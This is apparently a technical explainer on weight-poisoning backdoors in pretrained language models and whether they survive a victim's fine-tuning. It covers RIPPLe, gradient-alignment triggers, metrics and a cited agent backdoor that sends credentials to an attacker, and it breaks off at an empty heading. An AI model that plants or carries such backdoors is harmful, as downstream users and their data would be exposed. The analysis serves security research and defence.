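# How Backdoors in Pretrained Models Depend on the Match Between Poisoning Data and Fine-Tuning Data

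## Poisoned pretrained models and the data the attacker does not see

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test does not expose the backdoor. Weight poisoning plants a backdoor in the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of a pretrained model before other people download the model and train it further. This further training changes the weights, which can weaken or remove the backdoor. Whether it does depends partly on how closely the attacker's data resemble the downloader's data, which the attacker may never have seen.

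*New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of a pretrained model into three stages. During pre-training, which usually lasts weeks to months, a developer trains the model on a large general dataset. During fine-tuning, someone trains it further on data collected for one purpose, such as sorting customer reviews. At inference, users feed the model new inputs and act on its outputs. Because fine-tuning costs less than training a new model, many people start from weights published by strangers.

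The number of shared pretrained models has grown enormously. The most popular repository held 39 when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg wrote *BadNets* (2017), the paper that introduced backdoors in deep neural networks. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers about 2 million models on Hugging Face, now the central site for sharing them. Models made by supervised fine-tuning of another model account for 21% of downloads there, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), and some models go through a second round of further training. *Learning From the Best* (2026), which compares 66,909 of the site's models, finds that the popular ones have longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to code and papers, none of which is evidence about how the weights respond to a trigger.

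### What the attacker controls

Gu and colleagues described two ways a user can end up with a backdoored network. The user may outsource all of the training and receive a finished model, or download a pretrained model from a repository and adapt it. An attacker who delivers a finished model can expect its weights to stay the same, but one who publishes a pretrained model must account for further training that someone else designs. In both cases, the user can measure accuracy on held-out data, so the poisoned model must do well on clean inputs or nobody will use it.

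Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, carried the repository case over to language models and stated it formally. Write θ for the pretrained weights and FT(θ) for the weights after the victim's fine-tuning. Let L_P be a loss that is low when the model assigns triggered inputs to the label the attacker wants, which is the target class. The attacker looks for poisoned weights

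$$\theta_P = \arg\min_\theta \; L_P(\mathrm{FT}(\theta))$$

and must also keep the victim's own loss after fine-tuning about as low as clean weights would have made it. The difficulty lies in the operator FT. It depends on the victim's data, learning rate and optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), and the attacker controls none of them. Kurita and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the learning rate or optimiser, and they vary what the attacker knows about the data.

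Weight poisoning leaves the victim's own data clean, unlike data poisoning, in which the victim trains on a corrupted dataset supplied by the attacker. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) draws the same distinction and, like the 2020 study, assumes that unsuspecting victims follow a standard fine-tuning procedure.

A text classifier built on a pretrained model has two parts. The encoder, which is the pretrained part, turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. The classification head, a small layer on top, turns the vector into a label. *The Ripple Effect* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker adds a head for the task they want to attack to a clean encoder, then trains both on a dataset in which some examples carry the trigger and a false label. The attacker then removes the head and publishes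 the encoder. The victim adds a new head and trains it on clean data. The target class now remains only as a region of the encoder's vector space that the old head mapped to, say, "positive". Whether the new head maps that region to the same label depends on what the victim trains it on.

Victims also differ in how much of the model they retrain. In Kurita and colleagues' experiments, the victim updates every weight, while in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the victim freezes the encoder and trains only the head to save memory and computing time. Freezing leaves the attacker's encoder weights unchanged, so these results help show how a backdoor affects a new set of labels but provide little evidence about whether it survives changes to the encoder.

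### From a shared dataset to an unknown task

Suppose an attacker wants a review classifier to label any text positive if it contains the string "cf". The attacker takes IMDb, a public dataset of film reviews labeled positive or negative, inserts "cf" into some of the reviews, and marks those as positive. They then train BERT, a widely used encoder from 2018, on the altered dataset and publish the model. After that, the backdoor's effect depends on who downloads the model.

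The attacker is best placed if the victim fine-tunes on the same IMDb reviews the attacker used for poisoning. Kurita and colleagues use the term "full data knowledge" for the setting in which the attacker has the victim's fine-tuning dataset. An attacker has this knowledge when the victim uses a public benchmark, and comes close to it when the source of the victim's data can be scraped. Kurita and colleagues use this setting to estimate the upper limit of what poisoning can achieve, and they point out that relying on the dataset's secrecy is a poor defence.

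If an attacker poisons a model using film reviews and the victim fine-tunes it on product reviews, the task and both labels stay the same but the subject matter changes. This is domain shift, in which the attacker has data for a similar task from another domain. The film reviews are proxy data, a stand-in for the dataset the attacker cannot see. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes this attacker's knowledge as grey-box, meaning that the attacker knows the model's architecture and the task but not the victim's data or fine-tuning method. This is a modest assumption, since public datasets exist for many common tasks.

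However, some proxy datasets are much closer to the victim's data than others. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) requires only that the proxy have a similar label distribution, and gives IMDb as a proxy for SST-2. SST-2 consists of short passages from film reviews, so the two datasets share a subject as well as a task and differ mainly in length and style. Yelp restaurant reviews are less similar to SST-2 because they cover a different subject.

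The victim may instead want to sort news articles into topics such as sport and technology. The label set (the classes the classifier can output) then has no equivalent of "positive". The trigger may still move the encoder's vector to an unusual place, but the attacker cannot know in advance which topic the new head will assign to that place. Gu and colleagues had already built an image version of this case, in which the attacker backdoors a network on three classes of US traffic signs and the victim retrains it on five classes of Swedish signs. In a milder version, the victim still classifies sentiment but uses five grades instead of two.

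In the extreme case, the attacker doesn't know what task the victim will fine-tune the model for. Someone may fine-tune the film-review model to detect spam, or train a text-generating model with a similar backdoor on maths problems, which have no fixed list of labels. Some researchers deal with this by building a task-agnostic backdoor, which ties the trigger to a fixed internal representation instead of a label. The attacker then tries a few triggered inputs on the victim's finished model to find out which label they produce. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, instead keep the original target and test whether the backdoor still works on the original task. They use SST-2 to plant it in generative language models, fine-tune on clean SST-2 and then on code and maths, and test the sentiment prompts again. This test suits a generative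 model, which can still classify reviews after it has learned some maths, but not a classifier whose head the victim has replaced, because that classifier no longer performs the old task.

The survey by Cheng and colleagues classifies attacks under domain shift as task-agnostic. This is awkward because the attacker in that setting knows the task and picks a target class to suit it.

These cases are ordered from those where the attacker's data reveal the most about the victim's data to those where they reveal the least. The backdoor does not necessarily get weaker at each step, because other factors also matter. In the 2020 experiments, a higher learning rate weakened one sentiment backdoor more than a change of domain did.

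### How researchers score a backdoor

The main measure in the 2020 study is the label flip rate (LFR), the share of triggered inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class:

$$\mathrm{LFR} = \frac{\text{triggered non-target inputs classified as the target class}}{\text{all triggered non-target inputs}}$$

For the film-review backdoor, a tester inserts "cf" into each negative review in a held-out set and measures the percentage that the model classifies as positive. A clean model also misclassifies some texts, so a poisoned model's rate has to be compared with a clean model's. Kurita and colleagues measured rates for clean models of 4.2% on their sentiment data, 7.3% on toxicity and 0.4% on spam.

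Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. It also applies to models that generate text. Cui and colleagues train theirs to answer triggered prompts with a fixed refusal and count how often the refusal appears. For classifiers, ASR can be higher than LFR because some papers, such as Zhang and colleagues', put the trigger into every test example, including those that already belong to the target class. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a clean model that classifies 90% of each correctly and is unaffected by the trigger would have an ASR of 50% for the target "positive" and an LFR of 10%. A reported success rate of 60% would therefore be weak evidence of a backdoor if it were an ASR and strong evidence if it were an LFR.

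Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. Kurita and colleagues report accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for toxicity and spam. The F1 score of a class combines the share of its members that the model finds with the share of the model's assignments to that class that are correct. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. An LFR means little without clean performance, because a model that labels every text positive has an LFR of 100% but will be discarded by the victim.

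Cui and colleagues define persistence as attack success after the victim's fine-tuning divided by attack success at release. A backdoor that works on 80% of triggered inputs when the attacker publishes the model and on 60% after fine-tuning has a persistence of 75%. A weak attack can still have high persistence. One weight-editing method in their comparison has a persistence of 100% on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but it worked on only 49% of triggered inputs at release. Kurita and colleagues report the LFR after fine-tuning but not at release, so their tables show how strong the surviving backdoor is but not how much fine-tuning weakened it.

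When the target class is missing from the victim's label set, neither LFR nor persistence has its usual meaning. Gu and colleagues look at the fall in accuracy on triggered images. Zhang and colleagues compare how the model's outputs spread over the labels with and without the trigger, and express the difference as a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here P(x) is the share of triggered inputs that receive label x, and Q(x) is the share of clean inputs that receive it. The divergence is zero if the trigger leaves the distribution of labels unchanged. If a news classifier spreads clean articles evenly over four topics and the trigger sends every article to one of them, the divergence is log 4, about 1.39. A high divergence means that the trigger changes the distribution of predicted labels, but not necessarily toward the label the attacker wanted.

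### The 2020 experiments

Kurita and colleagues tested weight poisoning on three classification tasks. The attacker poisons the model with the victim's fine-tuning dataset in the full data knowledge setting and with a proxy dataset in the domain shift setting.

| Task | Victim's dataset | Proxy datasets | Target class | Average length in words | Triggers per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SST-2 | IMDb, Yelp, Amazon | positive | 11 | 1 |
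| Toxicity | OffensEval | Jigsaw, Twitter | non-toxic | 32 | 3 |
| Spam | Enron | Ling-Spam | non-spam | 328 | 30 |

The targets for toxicity and spam are those an attacker would choose to get past a filter. The triggers come from five rare letter strings, including "cf" and "bb", that each occur fewer than 5,000 times in a large corpus of books. A common word would set off the backdoor by accident, and the victim's fine-tuning would probably overwrite it. The number of triggers inserted rises with the length of the texts, at roughly one for every eleven words in all three tasks.

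Kurita and colleagues use uncased BERT-base, which ignores capitalization. The victim fine-tunes all of its weights for 3 epochs (passes through the dataset) at a learning rate of 2e-5, with 32 examples per update. For sentiment and toxicity, they also test a harsher setting, with a learning rate of 5e-5 and 8 examples per update. They report no spam results at the higher rate because training became unstable. They also repeated the sentiment experiments on XLNet, another pretrained language model, and reached the same conclusions.

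On the attacker's side, half of the examples in the poisoning dataset carry triggers, and some clean examples from outside the target class remain so that the model does not simply learn to output the target class every time. The study compares three methods:

- The BadNet baseline trains on the poisoned data and does nothing to withstand later fine-tuning.
- RIPPLe adds a penalty whenever the backdoor's gradient (the direction in which training on it pushes the weights) conflicts with the gradient expected from the victim's fine-tuning.
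- RIPPLES first performs embedding surgery, which replaces the vector of each trigger word with the average vector of words typical of the target class, and then runs RIPPLe.

Some details of the set-up affect how far the comparisons can be trusted. Kurita and colleagues tuned the attacks on poisoned IMDb data, allowing clean performance to drop by at most 2 points, and reused the settings elsewhere. For spam, the usual penalty prevented the backdoor from forming, so they used held-out Enron data to choose a much weaker one. Because Enron is the victim's dataset, the spam attacker under domain shift knows more about the victim's data than the term "domain shift" implies. It is also unclear how long the BadNet baseline was trained. The table of settings lists 1,250 steps for it and 5,000 for the other methods, but the accompanying text gives the baseline's limit as 5,000. If the table is right,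 some of the difference between methods may come from the amount of training.

The main results are single figures without error bars. For one sentiment attack, Kurita and colleagues repeated the poisoning five times with triggers in different random positions, and the LFR was 100% each time. This is reassuring for that setting, but the weaker results on toxicity and spam have no measure of spread.

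BERT-base is also small by later standards. Yang and colleagues place BERT among the pretrained models that a person can fine-tune on a consumer graphics card, and the 2020 study used it only to assign labels. Researchers have since tested larger models that generate text. Cui and colleagues, for example, tested models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters in experiments where the victim fine-tunes more than once and on tasks unrelated to the one the attacker poisoned.

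## How clean fine-tuning weakens a backdoor, and what proxy data can predict

The victim's data contain no triggers, so fine-tuning never corrects the backdoor directly. The backdoor weakens because it depends on the same weights as the victim's task, and a change that helps the model classify clean reviews can raise its loss on triggered ones. Kurita and colleagues treat this as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a second task overwrites weights needed for the first and makes the network worse at it. They analyse the weakening through the effect of a single training step.

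### The effect of one training step

The gradient of a loss is a vector with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves the weights a small distance against the gradient. Write g_P for the gradient of the backdoor loss at the published weights θ_P, and g_FT for the gradient of the victim's loss at the same point. One fine-tuning step with learning rate η moves the weights to θ_P − ηg_FT, and a Taylor expansion gives the change in the backdoor loss:

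$$L_P(\theta_P - \eta\, g_{FT}) - L_P(\theta_P) = -\eta\, g_P^{\top} g_{FT} + O(\eta^2)$$

The first term on the right is a linear approximation to the change, and the remainder, O(η²), becomes negligible as the step gets smaller. The inner product of the gradients is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If it is positive, the victim's step lowers the backdoor loss and reinforces the backdoor, and if it is negative, the step raises that loss and weakens the backdoor. The inner product is zero when the two losses depend on different weights, or when positive products for some weights cancel negative products for others.

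This derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but the victims in the 2020 experiments use Adam, which scales each weight's step according to that weight's past gradients. If the diagonal matrix D contains these scales, the relevant quantity is g_Pᵀ D g_FT, which can have a different sign from the plain inner product. In one test on sentiment, Kurita and colleagues replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent, and the LFR stayed at 100%. The choice of optimiser evidently did not decide the outcome there, although a small difference might not have been visible because the LFR cannot exceed 100%.

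### The RIPPLe penalty

To score one candidate set of poisoned weights exactly, the attacker would have to run the whole of the victim's fine-tuning on it, which is far too slow for a search over millions of weights. RIPPLe therefore accounts for the fine-tuning only through its first step, by minimising

$$L_P(\theta) + \lambda \max\!\left(0,\; -\nabla L_P(\theta)^{\top} \nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\right)$$

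where λ sets the weight of the penalty. An inner product of −0.4 costs the attacker 0.4λ, and any inner product of zero or more costs nothing. The penalty therefore discourages conflict between the gradients without rewarding agreement.

The inner product is symmetric, so it also gives the first-order effect of a poisoning step on the victim's loss. A negative value means that planting the backdoor makes the model worse at the victim's task. This fits the 2020 results, in which RIPPLe usually reduced clean performance less than the BadNet baseline did.

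Under domain shift, the attacker computes the penalty with the gradient of the same kind of loss on the proxy dataset. Kurita and colleagues argue from their results that even a crude proxy can be good enough. They judge each proxy by the LFR after fine-tuning, which depends on both the quality of the gradient estimate and everything else that happens during training.

### How a proxy can mislead the attacker

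Suppose a model has two weights and is trained with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient of the backdoor loss is (1, 0), so to first order this loss depends only on the first weight. The attacker's proxy data give a gradient of (0.5, 0.5), and the victim's data give (−0.4, 0.9).

| | Proxy data | Victim's data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning gradient | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.4, 0.9) |
| Inner product with the backdoor gradient | 0.5 | −0.4 |
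| First-order change in backdoor loss | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| RIPPLe penalty | 0 | 0.4λ |

The attacker predicts that fine-tuning will lower the backdoor loss by 0.05, but the victim's first step raises it by 0.04. Because the penalty on the proxy data is zero, RIPPLe gives the attacker no reason to change anything. The proxy is a fair match overall. The cosine similarity between its gradient and the victim's (the inner product divided by the two lengths) is about 0.36, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The two gradients have the same sign on the second weight but opposite signs on the first, which is the only weight the backdoor uses.

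A general bound on this error follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It is an original derivation and does not come from Kurita and colleagues. Let ĝ be the proxy gradient and g the victim's gradient. The predicted change in backdoor loss is −ηg_Pᵀĝ and the actual first-order change is −ηg_Pᵀg, so the two differ by

$$\eta\,\left|g_P^{\top}(\hat g - g)\right| \;\le\; \eta\,\lVert g_P\rVert\,\lVert \hat g - g\rVert$$

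In the example, the distance between the proxy gradient and the victim's is about 0.985, so the bound is 0.0985. The actual error is 0.09.

The attacker can trust the sign of the prediction if the inner product on the proxy data is larger than ‖g_P‖‖ĝ − g‖, because the bound then guarantees that the inner product on the victim's data is also positive. The example does not meet this condition, since 0.5 is less than 0.985. RIPPLe's penalty disappears once the proxy inner product reaches zero, so the method by itself leaves no margin for proxy error. An attacker with the victim's dataset needs a margin at the first step only for the noise of estimating a gradient on small batches.

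However, a large distance between the gradients does not guarantee a large error. If the victim's gradient were (0.5, −2), it would be 2.5 away from the proxy gradient, but the prediction would still be exactly right because the two would differ only on the weight that the backdoor does not use. Two review datasets can therefore differ greatly in subject matter and still give the same forecast for the backdoor. This may be why crude proxies sometimes work. It also makes similarity in topic or vocabulary an unreliable measure of how well a proxy dataset predicts the effect on the backdoor.

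### Gradient similarity in a language model

Cui and colleagues give the most direct figures linking gradient similarity to backdoor survival. They compare a trigger of rare tokens, chosen without regard to gradients, with one chosen so that the gradients of the backdoor and clean tasks point in similar directions. Both triggers have an ASR of 100% before fine-tuning on clean reviews from SST-2, the dataset the attacker used for poisoning.

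| Trigger | Cosine similarity of gradients | ASR at release | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 0.20 | 100% | 70% |
| Chosen for gradient alignment | 0.60 | 100% | 100% |

The difference is in the direction the gradient account predicts, but comparing two triggers cannot establish a correlation. Any other difference between the triggers could also explain the gap, including the optimisation itself. Cui and colleagues also optimised a trigger only for a low backdoor loss. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, this trigger kept an ASR of 91%, while the rare-token trigger fell to 70%. Optimising without aiming for alignment therefore recovered 21 of the 30 points. This optimisation may also have raised the trigger's gradient similarity, but the comparison of cosines does not include this trigger.

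The lower figure is also hard to reconcile with the theory. A similarity of 0.20 is positive, so under the first-order formula a small step should lower the backdoor loss, yet Cui and colleagues describe it as misalignment that makes clean training conflict with the backdoor. The fall to 70% must then come from something the initial cosine does not capture, such as later steps or differences between individual batches.

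Another possible explanation is where they measured the gradients. Their formula uses gradients with respect to the final layer's output vectors, partly because these have far fewer dimensions than the model has weights. Their pseudocode instead uses gradients with respect to the weights, which leaves some doubt about what the two cosines describe. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and converting a final-layer gradient into a weight gradient stretches some directions more than others. Suppose the final-layer gradients are (1, 1) for the backdoor and (1, −0.5) for the clean task, so their inner product is 0.5. If the second direction counts four times as much as the first after the conversion, the inner product becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the prediction reverses.

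*CHIPS* (2025), a study of how to choose training data for the image–text model CLIP, also relies on gradients in a small part of the network. It derives a lower bound on the correlation between alignment in that part and alignment over all the weights, and ranks training examples by the resulting score. With a good correlation, the ranking can be useful even if some scores have the wrong sign, but predicting whether a given victim will erode a backdoor requires the right sign.

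### Separating strength from compatibility

A backdoor might survive fine-tuning because fine-tuning does little to weaken it, or because it was so strong at release that it still works after losing some strength. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) try to separate these explanations in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They study language models that act as software-engineering agents, reading code and issuing commands. The trigger is a comment in the code, and the target behaviour is a command that sends a file of credentials to the attacker.

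They start from the same first-order expansion as the 2020 study and define two quantities at the time of release. Strength is

$$S = -\log(L_{bd} + \epsilon)$$

where L_bd is the backdoor loss and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. An increase of 1 in S means that the loss is about 2.7 times smaller. Compatibility is

$$C = \frac{G_{bd}^{\top} G_{cl}}{\lVert G_{bd}\rVert}$$

where G_bd is the backdoor gradient and G_cl the gradient on the victim's clean data. This is the length of the clean gradient's component along the backdoor gradient. In the two-weight example, C is 0.5 on the proxy data and −0.4 on the victim's. Unlike a cosine, C depends on the size of the clean gradient, so its values are not comparable with Cui and colleagues' 0.20 and 0.60.

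Measuring strength matters because backdoors that work every time all have the same ASR. Before fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues' unrefined backdoors had an ASR of 100% on models of three sizes, with strengths of 9.5, 10.9 and 10.0. Further training can raise strength well above these values without visibly changing the ASR at release. Two backdoors with the same ASR at release can therefore differ in how much they can weaken before their ASR falls.

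Zhan and colleagues trained two small sets of additional weights for the same backdoored model, one intended to change strength and the other compatibility. They added these to the model in different proportions to produce variants with strengths from 2.25 to 16.08 and compatibilities from −0.50 to 0.78. They then fine-tuned each variant on clean data at least twice and compared variants that were close on one measure but differed on the other.

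With compatibility held between −0.009 and 0.008, ASR after fine-tuning rose with strength, from 23% for the weakest variants to as much as 95% for the strongest. Within two narrow ranges of strength, 12.8 to 13.0 and 14.5 to 14.8, ASR generally rose with compatibility, though with some reversals. These sweeps are much better evidence than a comparison of two triggers because they cover many variants of one model and repeat the fine-tuning. The cause is still somewhat uncertain, because both sets of additional weights alter the same network and may change other properties that affect whether the backdoor survives.

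The strength result also suggests a limit to the first-order formula. A compatibility near zero implies almost no first-order change in the backdoor loss, yet the weakest variants ended with an ASR of 23%. Unless their ASR was already low at release, most of the drop came from effects that the formula leaves out.

In a separate test, slightly positive compatibility also did not preserve a weak backdoor. Zhan and colleagues designed a refinement that raises both strength and compatibility, then removed the part that builds strength. The resulting backdoor had a compatibility of 0.006 but a strength of only 5.5, and its ASR after fine-tuning was 5%. The unrefined backdoor on the same model still had an ASR of 20%, despite a compatibility of −0.079.

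The main limitation of the sweeps as evidence about proxy data is that they measure compatibility on the victim's own fine-tuning data. They show that the true gradient carries information about whether the backdoor survives, but they do not test whether an attacker could have estimated that gradient from other data. The sweeps also use an earlier data split in which the attacker's and victim's clean training sets have 470 complete examples in common.

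The full refinement comes closer to testing a proxy, because the attacker uses clean examples from tasks that do not appear in the victim's data. On these examples, refinement changed compatibility from negative to positive at all three model sizes (from −0.079 to 0.016 on the 7-billion-parameter model), and more of the backdoor survived fine-tuning. However, strength also rose, from 10.9 to 14.3 on that model, which means the loss was about 30 times smaller, so the improvement cannot be credited to the proxy gradient alone. The proxy data was also close to the victim's data, since both came from the same collection of software-engineering tasks.

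### From one step to thousands

In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the victim model is fine-tuned for 3,000 steps. The first-order formula applies at each step, but with gradients evaluated at the current weights, which the attacker cannot observe. Two gradients that agree at release may conflict after a few hundred steps, or the reverse. ASR fluctuated in these runs rather than falling steadily, as one would expect if the inner product changes from step to step. Random variation between batches would also produce fluctuations, as would the fact that ASR counts only complete successes.

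The formula becomes least informative when the attacker has trained the backdoor well. Keeping the next term in the expansion gives

$$\Delta L_P \approx -\eta\, g_P^{\top} g_{FT} + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_{FT}^{\top} H_P\, g_{FT}$$

where H_P, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the backdoor loss. At a minimum of that loss, g_P is zero, so the first term vanishes whatever the victim's data are. The curvature term cannot be negative there. To this order, then, a step in any direction raises the backdoor loss or leaves it unchanged.

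This effect is small for one step but can accumulate. With the victim's gradient from the earlier example, a backdoor gradient of zero, and a curvature of 1 in every direction, one step of size 0.1 raises the backdoor loss by about 0.005. Ten such steps in the same direction raise it by about 0.49, roughly a hundred times as much, because the loss grows with the square of the distance. After the first step, the backdoor gradient is no longer zero, so the inner product matters again.

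In the 2020 study's learning-rate test, Kurita and colleagues gave the attacker full data knowledge, so there was no proxy error, and used RIPPLES, whose penalty discourages a negative inner product. Raising the victim's learning rate from 2e-5 to 5e-5 still lowered the LFR from 100% to 65%. If the penalty had removed the conflict at release, a larger first step should have done no first-order harm, so the drop more likely came from curvature and from conflict that developed later in training. Using the higher learning rate for poisoning too did not help the attacker, which is evidence against a simple mismatch between the two rates as the explanation.

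*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tries to control curvature as well as direction. It trains a backdoor in image–text models so that the weights lie in a wide, flat region of the loss, where a given movement does less damage to the backdoor. The paper also claims to prove that the clean and backdoor gradients point in compatible directions within a "trust region" around the weights, but this guarantee no longer holds if fine-tuning moves the weights outside that region.

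A proxy's gradient can also become less accurate as training proceeds. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) studies the adaptation of CLIP to small datasets, without backdoors, and compares the gradient on a small training sample with the gradient on the full training set. The two agree to some extent early in training, but by the last checkpoint their cosine similarity is between −0.23 and 0.07, so the sample's gradient is almost useless or misleading as an estimate of the full gradient. The curvature of the two losses agrees even less and can differ from the outset. Part of the decline occurs because the model overfits the small sample, which would not happen in the same way with an attacker's proxy. Still, the result suggests that agreement measured at the start of training may not last.

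The gradient account helps explain why the same clean data eventually stop removing a backdoor. Once a model fits its training examples closely, their gradient is small and the weights barely move, whereas unfamiliar examples produce larger gradients. In a follow-up run, Zhan and colleagues trained for another 3,100 steps on the original data, and ASR fell only from 20% to 17%. Starting from near the end of that run, 3,100 steps on new examples reduced it to 2%. Unlike the original data, the new examples recorded unsuccessful attempts at the tasks, so novelty may not fully explain the larger drop.

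### The theorem on gradient alignment

Cui and colleagues support their method with a theorem and a corollary. The theorem concerns the gap between the backdoor loss L_b and the clean loss L_c on the task the attacker chose. Writing φ for the angle between their final-layer gradients, d for the diameter of the space in which the final-layer vectors lie, and β for a limit on how steep the losses can be, it states that

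$$|L_b - L_c| \le \beta d \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\varphi}$$

If the gradients point in exactly the same direction, the right-hand side is zero, so the two losses would have to be equal. The stated assumptions do not imply this. For example, the losses x and x + 5, for a single variable x, have identical gradients but always differ by 5. The proof recovers each loss by adding up its gradient from a starting point, and it implicitly assumes that the losses are equal at that point.

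The result still fails under that assumption. For example, the losses x and 2x are equal at x = 0 and their gradients point the same way, but the losses differ by 1 at x = 1. The proof treats the two gradients as equally long, although the theorem only assumes an upper limit on their lengths. The proof also assumes that the cosine at one point holds across the whole space.

The corollary is more relevant to survival. It is meant to bound the backdoor loss after fine-tuning has moved the weights by at most a distance Δ:

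$$L_b(\text{after}) \le L_b(\text{before}) + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - \upsilon\,\Delta\, G\cos\varphi$$

Here G is an upper limit on the length of the final-layer gradients, and υ is a constant that converts them into weight gradients. The proof treats the entire fine-tuning run as one step along the clean gradient at release. It also replaces the length of the backdoor gradient with its upper limit in a term that lowers the bound, so when the cosine is positive, the bound is lower than the argument justifies. For a well-trained backdoor, the actual gradient is close to zero, so alignment offers almost no protection at first order.

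A correct version is available under the same one-step assumption. If β limits the curvature of the backdoor loss, the loss cannot rise as long as the weights move no further than

$$\frac{2\,\lVert\nabla L_b\rVert\cos\varphi}{\beta}$$

where φ is now the angle between the gradients with respect to the weights. Other things being equal, a cosine of 0.6 covers three times the distance that a cosine of 0.2 does. This preserves the intuition behind the method but promises much less. Even with perfectly aligned gradients, the guarantee lapses if the weights move too far.

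The one-step assumption also restricts the corollary to victims who train on the attacker's chosen task, because the assumed update follows that task's clean gradient. A victim who fine-tunes on another task, such as maths, follows a different gradient. Cui and colleagues nevertheless cite the analysis as support for backdoors surviving fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Their experiments may show that this happens, but the corollary does not explain it.

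### Whether similar tasks cause less forgetting

The gradient-alignment method rests on a broader claim that a model is less likely to forget an old task when the new task is more similar to it. Cui and colleagues credit this finding to *Beyond Not-Forgetting* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2022). If this were true in general, it would suggest that a backdoor survives best when the victim's data resemble the attacker's.

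Lin and colleagues offer the claim as an intuition, then define similarity in terms of gradients. Two tasks are positively correlated if the new task's gradient at the start of training has a sufficiently positive cosine with the old task's gradient. Under this definition, less forgetting at the first step is close to a restatement of the first-order formula, and it does not follow that the same holds for tasks with similar subjects or labels. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* (2026), which builds on the same criteria, states explicitly that a new task's gradient can lie largely in the directions an old task uses and still have the wrong sign.

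Lin and colleagues prove that longer training does not raise the old task's loss if the gradients stay positively correlated at every step and the learning rate is small enough. The maximum learning rate is proportional to 1/k^1.5, where k is the number of steps, so for 3,000 steps it is about 164,000 times smaller than for one. The total distance the weights may move therefore also shrinks as k grows. The maximum learning rate is also proportional to the length of the old task's gradient, so it is again small when the model has learned that task well. Lin and colleagues also illustrate a case in which training on a new task at first helps an old one and later conflicts with it.

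The experiments test a method that checks the correlation during training and stops changing the weights in directions important to an old task once the check fails. On two image benchmarks, average accuracy on earlier tasks rose by 0.13 and 0.23 percentage points. On the other two, it was unchanged or fell by 0.02 points. The gains are small, and the method was designed to produce them. The experiments also don't include ordinary fine-tuning, which is what the victim of a poisoned model uses. The results show that this kind of training can slightly improve accuracy on an old task, but not that similar tasks generally cause less forgetting.

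Studies that vary similarity more directly have instead found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) finds this by mixing data from the original task into a dissimilar second task in varying proportions. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) cites several earlier works with the same result. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) derives the pattern exactly for two linear regression tasks, provided the model has suitably more parameters than it needs to fit the data. However, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in a 2013 study, the effect of similarity varied with the network's activation function.

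These results count against a simple rule that closer data preserve a backdoor, but they do not establish another rule, because a backdoor differs from the old tasks in these experiments. At the highest level of similarity in the 2020 mixing experiment, the network rehearses the original task by training on its data again. The equivalent for a backdoor would be fine-tuning on triggered examples, which the victim does not have. A victim who trains on exactly the attacker's reviews rehearses the clean task, which may work against the backdoor because the clean data train the model to label a hostile review negative, while the backdoor requires it to label the same review positive once "cf" appears. Having the victim's dataset does not by itself reduce this conflict, but it lets the attacker measure the conflict accurately and reduce it before release.

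## Trigger words when the two datasets differ in vocabulary

Attackers usually choose rare words as triggers because fine-tuning barely changes the weights that belong to a rare word. A language model such as BERT first replaces each word, or piece of a word, with a vector called its embedding, which it looks up in a table with one row for each vocabulary entry. The trigger therefore has its own row of weights, while all words share the weights in the layers above.

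Let t_i be the word at position i in the victim's texts and e_i the vector that the model looks up there. The gradient for the row E_w of a word w is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_w} = \sum_{i:\,t_i=w} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}$$

If "cf" never appears in the victim's data, the sum has no terms and the gradient is exactly zero. The row then adds nothing to the inner product of the backdoor and fine-tuning gradients, and the gradients from clean training cannot change the values the attacker stored in it. Weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, can still change the row, but the LFR stayed at 100% when Kurita and colleagues added a small amount of it to the victim's fine-tuning.

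*Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared the word embeddings of a BERT model trained on poisoned SST-2 data with those of the original BERT. It found that the distance a word's embedding had moved was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the word's frequency in normal text. The ratio of distance to log frequency was 0.44 for the trigger, which is rare in normal text but common in the attacker's poisoned data, and below 0.1 for other words.

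The same study fine-tuned poisoned models on 64 clean examples, and the ASR stayed at or very near 100% on all three sentiment datasets. This is weak evidence that rare triggers help, because 64 examples were also too few to remove backdoors triggered by a whole sentence without rare words, which survived equally well.

### When the victim's data contain the trigger

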